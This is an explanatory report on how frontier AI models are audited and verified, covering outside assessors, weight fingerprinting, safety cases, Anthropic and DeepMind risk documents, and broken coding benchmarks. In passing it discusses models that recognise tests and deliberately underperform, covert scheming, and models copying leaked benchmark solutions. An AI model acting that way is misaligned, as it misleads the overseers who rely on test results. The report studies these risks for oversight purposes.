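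Von Arx also objected that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The programme is new and OpenAI set it up voluntarily, but it falls well short of what Altman promised.

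### The White House accord

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division signed the accord on September 29. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no way to enforce it. The accord originally had no dates, but the companies agreed to some in early December. The Jerusalem Post lists them in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

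By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have an independent board committee review its compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for auditors by signing a contract with one.

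Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not say what qualifications assessors need, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules, but she is right that the accord leaves these points open. Illinois will legally require yearly audits, but only from 2028.

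In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to distinguish strong audits from weak ones. The levels run from AAL-1, at which auditors examine a system for a limited time, to AAL-4, at which verification is continuous and would hold up even if the developer tried to deceive the auditors. The embedded assessments of 2026 seem much closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-4. Transluce, for example, has a few weeks, and OpenAI decides what Transluce sees. At AAL-4, auditors would presumably need records directly from the company's systems, so that nobody could remove an unfavorable result first.

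### Fingerprints of a model

Some checks require less trust in the company because they rely partly on mathematics or hardware. The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A standard function called SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single number in the file gives a very different one.

Before a test, the developer computes the hash of the model's weights and gives it to the tester, who records it with the results. At release, someone with access to the weights computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the files are the same. To cheat, a developer would need two different models with the same hash. Finding them would take about 2<sup>128</sup> tries, or 3 × 10<sup>38</sup>, even if the developer could choose both files freely.

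A hash can also help show whether a developer has reported all its results. The developer lists its planned tests, adds a random string so that nobody can guess the contents, and publishes the hash of the whole document. After testing, it reveals the document, and anyone can check whether it dropped a test with a bad result. This would not expose a test that the developer ran but never listed.

Fingerprints have other limits. Customers of a hosted service cannot see which file is running. The filters and instructions around the model also affect its behaviour, so they need their own fingerprints. A mismatch does not show whether a change matters, because compressing the weights changes the hash as completely as retraining the model to be dangerous would.

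### Private tests on private models

A developer does not want to hand over its weights, and a government may not want to reveal its test questions, especially if they are classified. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account of a meeting in May that FAR.AI helped to host, describes a way round this with secure hardware. In outline, it works like this:

1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that will run the test, and both compute its hash.
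2. A chip with a secret key from its manufacturer loads the program into encrypted memory.
3. The chip signs a statement of which program it has loaded, and both sides check the signature and the hash.
4. The developer sends the encrypted weights, and the tester sends the encrypted questions.
5. The program runs the test and releases only the score.

Both sides have to trust the chip's manufacturer and how it manages the keys. The hardware also gives limited protection against physical tampering, so it may need a sealed enclosure. Current secure systems are generally not practical for running the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes of memory.

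Cryptographic proofs remove the need to trust a chip. The developer commits to a set of weights using a kind of fingerprint, runs the model and produces a proof that the answer came from those weights. With a zero-knowledge proof, the checker learns nothing else about the weights.

Many such proofs rely on polynomials, which are sums of powers of a variable. The developer turns the model's long series of additions and multiplications into polynomials that satisfy an equation only if every step is correct. After the developer has fixed the polynomials, the checker tests the equation at a random value. Two different polynomials of degree *d* agree at no more than *d* values. If the degree is a million and the checker chooses among 2<sup>128</sup> values, a false calculation has only about a 3 × 10<sup>−33</sup> chance of passing.

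The difficulty is that producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model. If proving were 10,000 times slower, a one-second answer would need almost three hours of proving, and a test with 3,000 such answers would need nearly a year on one machine. Researchers at the workshop reported that the gap has narrowed over the past two years, and that proofs fast enough to keep up with frontier models are increasingly plausible in the coming years.

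A cheaper method is to rerun a sample of the model's answers on a trusted machine and compare the results. If a developer secretly used a different model for 1 percent of answers, and the switch always changed the output, checking 299 random answers would give a 95 percent chance of catching it. Reruns can differ slightly even when the model is the same, partly because chips may add numbers in a different order, but *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a prototype that overcomes this.

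Proving which model is running is probably the most practical use for now. Developers have their own reason to want it, because it would reveal tampering by an insider. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties each answer to a particular set of weights.

All these tools can prove that someone ran a test, but not that the test was good. A proof that a model solved 11 of 40 challenges would still be valid if the testers had given the model too few attempts, or if the model had recognised the test and deliberately underperformed.

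### Making safety claims reproducible

To judge whether a test was good, other researchers need its questions, instructions and scoring rules. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a developer may report that outside testers found no dangerous uplift in biology without saying how they tested or how much uplift would have counted as dangerous.

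They want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require that papers list every such claim and assign it to one of three tiers.

| Tier | What the researchers disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Questions, code, scoring rules and model version | Ordinary scientific conclusions |
| Controlled | The same material, but only to a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | Strong conclusions with stated limits |
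| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background information, but not a decision to release |

The third tier is the most useful part of the proposal because a company that kept its evidence private could no longer cite it in a paper to show that a model is below a threshold. However, the rule would apply only to papers at one conference, and developers usually justify releases in system cards and risk reports that no conference reviews.

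The main objection to disclosure is that it can expose hazards or trade secrets. Questions about making a pathogen might help someone make one, and details of faster training would help competitors. Even confidential sharing adds risk, because attackers can target the auditor. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March and tried but failed to reach internal data in May. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive.

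These are good reasons not to publish everything, but they do not justify showing the evidence to only one assessor. Outsiders cannot easily judge Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's report, because information that could dangerously speed up other developers is also commercially valuable. A second group of experts with secure access could check METR's reading of the evidence while keeping that evidence confidential.

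### Who can be an auditor

Refusing payment does not make an assessor fully independent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke its access at any time.

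The most serious concern is that an assessor may soften its findings for fear of losing access. Other donors can reduce the financial pressure, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR has also publicly contradicted Anthropic over the early warning threshold, which is some evidence that it is willing to disagree. But Anthropic can still dismiss its assessor, which a bank cannot do to its supervisor.

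Some assessors also have commercial interests. Apollo promotes its own monitoring tool, Watcher, which AI developers might buy. Goodfire will use its own platform at OpenAI, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Readers should know about these interests, though they do not invalidate an assessor's findings.

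Auditor competence is a separate problem, because an audit of a frontier developer needs two kinds of expert. Desai distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them, from assurance professionals, who know how to examine a company's controls and records.

Even a skilled and independent team may have few standards to audit against. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not yet make standard claims about the risk of losing control of a model, and there are no agreed methods for measuring it. An accountant can compare a company's books with accounting rules, but METR had to decide for itself what would count as a doubling in the pace of research. Other researchers could help to settle such methods if they could see the evidence and dispute how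 an assessor read it, but Anthropic redacted most of that material.

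## Safety cases: putting the evidence into one argument

A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, linked to the evidence for that claim. It shows an auditor why the developer thinks the test results justify a release, which the results alone may not show. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other industries followed after serious accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Buhl and colleagues explain that until then companies had mostly shown that their designs obeyed set rules, which did not encourage them to examine the safety of the whole system.

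A safety case therefore has to argue that the model is safe enough to release. Running the best available tests is not enough, because a developer could run them all and still release a dangerous model. A developer that shows its model is below the thresholds in its own policy also has to argue that a model below those thresholds is safe enough.

### A short safety case

A safety case starts with a top claim, which the developer divides into sub-claims. Each sub-claim needs evidence. The developer also lists the assumptions under which the argument holds and the known objections to it, which safety engineers call defeaters.

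A safety case's top claim has to be precise. In a sketch for a frontier model, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Cyber risk is harder to put into numbers, so a developer might define it by comparing the model's skills with people's.

Suppose the developer in the earlier invented example also has a smaller model. On the same 40 hacking challenges, apprentices in computer security solve 20, and the developer's threshold is 16. After full elicitation, the smaller model solves 9. The developer's top claim is that offering this model as a hosted service for six months will give novices no serious help with a cyberattack. The developer defines serious help as raising a novice to roughly an apprentice's level.

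| Sub-claim | Evidence | Known objection |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiting software flaws is among the easiest routes to serious harm | Specialists compared it with other kinds of attack | An easier route may be secret or undiscovered |
| A model that could give serious help would solve at least 16 challenges | Apprentices solve 20 | The help might involve skills that the challenges do not test |
| The model's best score is below 16 | It solves 9 with better tools, more attempts and extra training | Outsiders may have better methods |
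| The model did not deliberately do badly | Training on correct solutions barely changed its score | The training may not have covered every skill |
| The score will stay below 16 for six months | New tools added at most 4 to earlier models' scores in that time | A much better tool could appear |

The developer assumes that the weights stay secret and that it does not retrain the model. If these assumptions and all five sub-claims are true, the top claim follows.

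Writing the argument down exposes a gap in the evidence. Many real attacks begin with a deceptive email to an employee, but none of the 40 challenges tests whether the model can write one. The developer has to add such a test or limit its top claim to attacks on software.

### When a piece of evidence fails

Suppose an outside tester now discovers that the developer's test software deleted the model's notes after every command. The developer fixes the software, and the model solves 17 challenges. The sub-claims about its best score and its score over the next six months are now false, so the whole argument fails, even though the other three sub-claims are as well supported as before. The model may still give novices no serious help, but the developer no longer has a good reason to say so.

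The developer could run a trial with novices and use the result in place of the benchmark. It could also rely on safeguards, but that would be a new argument and would need new evidence, because nobody has yet attacked this model's filters. It cannot reasonably raise the threshold to 18 after seeing the score.

Other errors do less damage. If apprentices actually solve 18 challenges, not 20, the developer might lower its threshold to 14. The original score of 9, plus 4 for new tools, would be 13, still just below the threshold.

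A sub-claim can also fail when every test was accurate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for these chats for eleven months, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. Tests of the filters' effectiveness could all have been correct, but an argument that relied on them would have been unsound for those chats. A developer should therefore treat "the filter is switched on" as a sub-claim with its own evidence, such as a daily test request that the filter should block.

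### Combining confidence

Suppose the developer's five sub-claims are independent and it is 95 percent sure of each. The chance that all five are true is 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or about 77 percent. To be 95 percent sure of the whole argument, the developer would have to be about 99 percent sure of each sub-claim. If the sub-claims are not independent, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 75 percent, if no two are ever false together, to 95 percent, if all five are always true or false together.

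The 77 percent is the chance that the argument is sound. The model may be safe even if the argument is not, but the developer has not resolved the other 23 percent of doubt. When releasing a dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying a safe one, a chance of danger much smaller than 23 percent is enough reason to wait.

An argument becomes weaker with each extra step it depends on, but separate evidence for the same claim strengthens it. If two tests each wrongly pass 10 percent of dangerous models and their errors are independent, only 1 percent of dangerous models will pass both.

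However, the errors may have a common cause, as with layered filters. Suppose 5 percent of dangerous models recognise both tests and deliberately do badly on them, while the remaining errors are independent. Each test still clears 10 percent of dangerous models, but now about 5.3 percent are cleared by both. A third test of the same kind would hardly help, because it would also clear the models that recognise tests.

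Two tests can also share more ordinary flaws. The same team may have written the prompts for both, or the same automated grader may have scored the results of both. A developer gains more from evidence with different weaknesses, such as records of how the model behaved in real work, than from another version of a test it has already run.

### Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim was that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation to do this. It used tests to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

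*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers examined the safety case for about one day a week over three months. The reviewers praised DeepMind for stating its argument unusually clearly and for publishing its tests. Their most serious objection was to the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, because no test of Gemini could support that premise.

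DeepMind had based this premise on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. It described the evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found little more than a short paragraph about how oversight of employees had worked in the past. They gave two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

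Knight Capital's loss is below the $1 billion that the reviewers used to define severe harm. Both cases were also accidents, and a model that caused such a failure on purpose would have to make the change look innocent. But CrowdStrike's update passed ordinary checks even though nobody was trying to hide anything, so a saboteur might need only modest stealth. The objection therefore seems right, and it weakens DeepMind's conclusion even if all the test results were accurate.

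The reviewers also could not tell exactly what DeepMind was claiming to be safe. The case did not define severe harm or specify whether "the model" included its tools, memory and filters. It covered "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It also did not specify what changes would mean the argument no longer held, although DeepMind had commercial reasons to improve some of the abilities that, according to the case, Gemini lacked.

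Barrett and colleagues studied Google's safety framework and the documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro but could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to release the model. The case may have been only a research exercise, which would make some of its gaps more forgivable. DeepMind may also have had some of the missing documents but not shared them, since the reviewers had little contact with the company beyond an early clarification of the top claim and comments on a draft. But without knowing whether DeepMind relied on the case, outsiders cannot treat it as an example of the evidence the company requires for a release.

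### Do safety cases suit AI?

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without following enough of the method behind it. In established industries, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and keep updating it until they retire the system. AI developers usually write theirs once the model exists, to show that tests found nothing wrong. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and firing birds into a finished engine is only one of many checks. For AI, such decisions might include removing weapons information from the training data or considering the dangers of a new model design before building it.

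They also criticise the cyber safety case template by Goemans and colleagues for attaching test results directly to a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, without an argument for why those results are enough. Their most awkward point for supporters of AI safety cases is that the method's record in aviation and nuclear power, which supporters cite as the reason to use it, is weak evidence for a version that leaves out most of what those industries do.

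The Hugging Face attack happened during development, which supports the criticism about timing. But nobody can yet reliably predict which abilities or habits a training run will produce, whereas engineers can calculate how a thicker engine blade will behave. An AI safety case therefore has to rely more on tests of the finished product than an engine's does.

A safety case has to justify each step of its argument, which is hard when experts do not agree on the methods. Ziosi and colleagues write that rapid change has left the field without a stable scientific consensus, and that new safety practices for frontier AI may not fit established risk management or may even undermine it. Methods for anticipating misuse are also immature, partly because what a model can do depends on the prompts and tools other people give it.

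Buhl and colleagues reply that this is a reason to prefer safety cases to fixed rules. A rule that prescribes a particular test may soon be obsolete, whereas a safety case lets the developer use any method that suits the system and that it can defend. The case can also specify when it expires. In their sketch, the developer allows for a year of expected improvements in prompting and tools, and must write a new case once the model exceeds that margin.

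This reply is convincing only if someone can review the cases quickly. Anthropic's August risk report covered the period up to July 15. METR's review of its section on automated research appeared on November 5, just over 16 weeks after that date. By then, a case valid for six months from July 15 would have been more than halfway to expiry.

Another objection is that a developer who sets out to argue that a model is safe will look mainly for evidence that it is. Feakins and colleagues cite Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They answer that developers making a good safety case gather evidence about risk throughout development, and warn against "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues concede that little empirical evidence shows safety cases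 work in any industry, though most practitioners believe they do. For AI, the best protection against paper safety is probably a reviewer who is free to reject the argument.

### Anthropic's risk reports

The nearest working example is the series of risk reports Anthropic introduced in February 2026. In its policy updates, Anthropic says they "quantify risk across all our deployed models", although the overall ratings are words such as "low". For each danger, the February report covered the threat, the models concerned, their abilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the overall level of risk. It also discussed future models.

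The August report is 186 pages long and covers misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. Its section on misalignment is the closest to a safety case. Anthropic makes eight main claims there, several with numbered sub-claims, and lists the limitations of its argument. It distinguishes known misalignment from two unknown kinds: pervasive misalignment, which would appear across a wide range of situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in conditions that tests might miss.

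For each kind, the risk is the probability that it exists, multiplied by the harm it would be expected to cause and by the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of having a hidden fault, the fault would have a 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe if nobody intervened, and safeguards would have an 80 percent chance of preventing that catastrophe. The risk is then 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.04 percent. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz accepts the formula but doubts that anyone can measure its inputs.

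Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, such as carrying out complicated plans without revealing them in their written reasoning. Anthropic acknowledges that if this claim is false, many of the others fail too, so the eight claims are less independent than they appear. The company judged that they supported a rating of "very low" risk but chose "low" because it had become less certain, which is a sensible way to allow for errors in the argument.

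Mowshowitz also rejects the claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe from pervasive, undetected misalignment. He reasons that the safeguards have probably missed any misalignment that has gone undetected. That is true of monitoring, but less so of limits on access, which can block a harmful action even if nobody knows why the model attempted it.

### What outside reviewers disputed

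Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of a risk report, and since April it has had to approve the company's choice of reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the Trust did not request a review of the August report. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, under agreements with Anthropic. The report also contains a review by Claude, which can find errors but is hardly independent, since the report is about Claude models.

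The sharpest dispute was over the February report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Part of its evidence was a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) found that the survey had too few participants, overly coarse answer options and poorly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's broader objection was that the argument left out the danger of AI speeding up research substantially long before it could do all the work.

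METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with that conclusion, because its own tests and the absence of any public report of such automation had since provided better evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* is an updated version that accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. It also found that the report's evidence was inadequate.

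Reviewing the reasoning gives more warning of future errors than reviewing only the conclusion. A reviewer who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing to dispute, but Anthropic could have used the same weak survey to reach a false conclusion about its next model.

The reviews of the August report differed greatly in depth. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. For the section on automated research, METR had extensive access to other internal data, but it says that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make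 of it.

### Absolute risk and added risk

A sound argument can lead to different decisions depending on what the developer compares its model with. Absolute risk is the danger a model would pose if no other AI had the same capabilities. Added risk, also called marginal risk, is the extra danger it creates when rivals have already released similar models. Anthropic considers both in its August report.

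Suppose that, without AI, the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 1 percent a year. Three developers have similar models, and releasing any one of the models would raise the chance to 1.5 percent. Releasing all three would raise it no further, because an attacker needs only one. Each model has an absolute risk of half a percentage point. But once one is available, the other two developers can truthfully say that their models add no risk. The first can say that the others were about to release theirs anyway, so all three have an excuse even though the public is exposed to the extra half point of risk.

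The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Responsible Scaling*, an earlier comparison of company policies with government guidance, offers a way to avoid this. It recommends defining thresholds by the risk above a baseline without AI, such as a 0.01 percentage-point chance of a biological catastrophe that would not otherwise have been possible. Under that definition, a rival's release does not make the next model look safer.

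The argument for using added risk is that it measures what the developer's decision will change. Holding back a model that adds no danger protects nobody and deprives legitimate users of its benefits. The argument is strongest when a rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can recall them. It is weaker when the rival's model is a hosted service, which the rival could still withdraw or protect with better filters. The calculation should also include the possibility that a release may push competitors to release their next models sooner.

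The choice also changes the evidence a developer needs. Suppose 10 percent of novices complete a simulated attack with a search engine, 30 percent with a rival's model and 32 percent with the new one. To estimate absolute risk, researchers would compare the new model with the search engine, and about 50 people in each group would give them an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To estimate added risk, they would compare the new model with the rival's, and they would need about 8,400 people in each group for the same chance of detecting a difference of two percentage points. A trial of ordinary size would probably find no significant difference, and a developer could mistake that for proof that its model adds no risk.

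A developer that relies on added risk also needs evidence about models it does not control, and its estimate of that risk can change suddenly if one of them is withdrawn. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June, any competitor that had used it as the baseline for a safety case would have had to find another baseline or redo the argument.

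## Who settles a disagreement about a test

A reviewer who rejects part of a developer's safety case can publish an objection but usually cannot overrule the developer. More data would settle some of these disputes. Others are about how much risk is acceptable, so they could continue even if both sides agreed on every test result. The table separates the two for five common disagreements, using the invented developer with 40 hacking challenges and a threshold of 16.

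| Disagreement | In the example | What more data could settle | What remains a judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Whether to test deceptive emails as well as software flaws | Which skills real attackers use | Which harms matter enough to test for |
| How hard to push the model | Whether to allow one attempt or 100 | Whether the score is still rising with more attempts | How skilled and patient an attacker to plan for |
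| Who grades | Whether a program or a specialist decides that an attack works | How often the two disagree, and on which answers | Whose standard suits the decision |
| What counts as a pass | Whether the threshold should be 16 or 12 | How much a model with each score helps novices | How much risk is acceptable |
| Who may see the test | Whether to publish the challenges | How much scores rise after publication | Whether outside checking is worth the risk of helping attackers |

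Graders can disagree widely about the same work. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written solutions that passed a benchmark's automated tests. More verdicts would make that estimate more precise but would not show which grader to use. A maintainer may reject code that works but is badly written, which is a sensible standard for someone hiring a programmer. An attacker needs only code that works, so the automated tests may be the better guide to danger.

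Data helps least in settling disagreements about the pass mark. Where someone sets it depends on how they weigh a false alarm against a miss, and more testing of the model would not change that judgment.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, each based on a real problem in open-source software. A model reads a description of the problem and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. OpenAI created it in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 existing tasks and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

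By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether this was due to the models or the test. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any problem they reported. The engineers found serious faults in 59.4 percent of the tasks. For example, some tests required a function name that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected solutions that worked.

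Eighty-two of the 500 tasks were faulty. A model that failed all of them and solved the rest would score 83.6 percent, so the best models may already have been close to the highest score they could fairly reach.

Leaked answers had the opposite effect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and on one of them it used the software's later release notes in its reasoning. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three could reproduce details of some original solutions or task descriptions. In February, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, advised other developers to do the same, and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI.

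The replacement soon had similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Automated agents, with a researcher making the final judgment, identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Five engineers reviewed each suspect task and formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, on July 8 according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*.

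OpenAI was not a neutral judge, because its own models competed on the benchmark and it released GPT-5.6 Sol that same week. But the tasks were public, so others could check its findings, and Scale AI's own review led to even more changes. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes how 23 engineers spent 404 hours ruling on every problem that two further audits had flagged, and rejected some of the complaints. They kept a rewrite of a task's instructions only if a second engineer, who had not seen the original, could use the new text alone to write a solution that passed the hidden tests.

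Scale AI repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89. Many of the repairs only corrected the grading software, so Scale AI's total does not contradict OpenAI's lower estimate. The team also cut off internet access, because one model had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the team blocked the site with those solutions, the model solved only 237 of the 351.

OpenAI controlled only its own reporting, and Scale AI only its own version of the test. Other groups have made their own corrections. *One to More, More to One* (2026) uses 618 of the original tasks, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a version that revises 102. Two companies could report "SWE-bench Pro" scores from different sets of tasks. This matters for safety because OpenAI uses coding results in its release decisions, and a test that rejects correct solutions will make a model look less capable than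 it is.

### Procedures from other fields

Researchers in other fields have ways to settle such disputes before the result makes compromise harder. The simplest is to fix the analysis in advance, as the team behind the biology laboratory trial did. In the invented example, the developer and its critic could agree on the number of attempts, the threshold and how to treat crashed runs before either sees a score, so neither could change the rules afterwards.

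A written plan can also limit what auditors claim. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) tested whether five safety benchmarks respond more to changes in meaning than to changes in wording. They had planned for people to check whether the changes worked as intended, but later dropped that step. As their plan specified for that case, they withdrew the claim that their measure showed construct validity.

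Their study also shows why auditors' own work needs checking. While fixing one bug in their software, they introduced another that made the measured effect of rewording exactly zero. They noticed it only when they inspected individual outputs. A reader who saw only the final figures could have concluded that the benchmarks were unusually stable.

Several laboratories can also run the same test. Suppose three laboratories each run the 40 challenges five times on the same model. Two of them average 11 and 12 solved challenges, while the third averages 19. If each laboratory's scores vary by only one or two between runs, chance is unlikely to explain the third laboratory's higher average. The laboratories can compare their setups and may find that only the third let the model keep notes between commands.

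Agreement between laboratories doesn't prove that a score is right, because three that all deleted the notes would agree on one that is too low. It is better for them to reproduce one result exactly and then each try to improve on it. The Center for AI Safety reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it took the first step, checking its own setup by reproducing the score that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4.

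Researchers who disagree sometimes design a test together, which psychologists call adversarial collaboration. They agree beforehand what each possible result would mean, often with a neutral person to manage the work. Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth, for example, had published conflicting findings about whether happiness keeps rising with income. They reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator, and reported in 2023 that happiness keeps rising for most people but levels off among the unhappiest. Amazon and Anthropic could have designed the harder test that the Fable 5 dispute lacked together this way.

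A formal appeal is useful when the two sides cannot agree even on a procedure. An athlete who fails a drug test, for example, can ask for a second sample, taken at the same time, to be tested as a check on the first. The athlete can also challenge the penalty before the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which can consider whether it is fair. A similar system for AI would need a deadline and a rule about whether the model stays on sale during the appeal. If a mistaken release could do far more harm than a delay, the model should stay off the market until the appeal is decided.

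### Four proposals for a referee

These procedures still need someone with the authority to impose them. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a new American standards body in July 2026. He would base it on FINRA, a private regulator that brokerage firms pay for and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that developers at first voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests have been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them to enter the US market. He adds in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that most of the body's board should be independent.

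Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers the example of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he calls for mandatory outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Anthropic (2026) published a more detailed framework with the essay in June. By contrast, the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

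Anthropic later circulated a draft bill in Congress that would make it harder to block a model. Politico published the confidential text on October 16. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, explains that a model could be blocked only if the risk were foreseeable and imminent and met the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage as in California's law. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to stop the model.

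Jake Taylor, who helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST in 2023, wants public tests instead of a new industry body. Taylor (2026) proposes in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that CAISI publish one set of evaluations alongside the government's classified ones. Federal agencies could then require evidence from the public tests before buying an AI system.

| Proposal | Who pays | Power to block | Appeal | Who chooses the tests |
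|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis | Mostly the industry | None at first; later, a model must pass to enter the US market | None described | The standards body, at first in consultation with developers |
| Amodei and Anthropic's June framework | Public money or a common industry fund, among other options | The government, by one of several suggested routes | Fast court review, as one option | Developers and outside evaluators, who would have to meet set standards |
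| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer may pay, if the fee does not depend on the result | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The court decides every question afresh | Evaluators who certify themselves; the department could not set standards for them |
| Taylor | Congress | None, but agencies could decline to buy | None described, though outsiders could rerun the tests | CAISI, with engineers working alongside developers |

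The main objection to Hassabis's plan is that the companies would fund the body that judges them. Taylor argues that the plan would put measurement "inside the institutions being measured". Taylor also has an interest, because he runs a company that develops AI with verifiable results.

FINRA's record partly supports this objection. In 2021 it gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a consulting firm's finding that FINRA labelled no firms in the first year, although at least 13 seemed to qualify. The consulting firm advises lawyers who bring securities cases, so it may be inclined to find fault.

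Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three former officials and policy researchers, make a more detailed criticism in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. They accept that a body like FINRA could work but list five unresolved problems. The body might lack independence from the companies, and it would hold secrets that foreign spies want. Allies might not trust an American body that the industry pays for. It would need guaranteed access to models and enough skilled staff. The science of testing models is also still unsettled.

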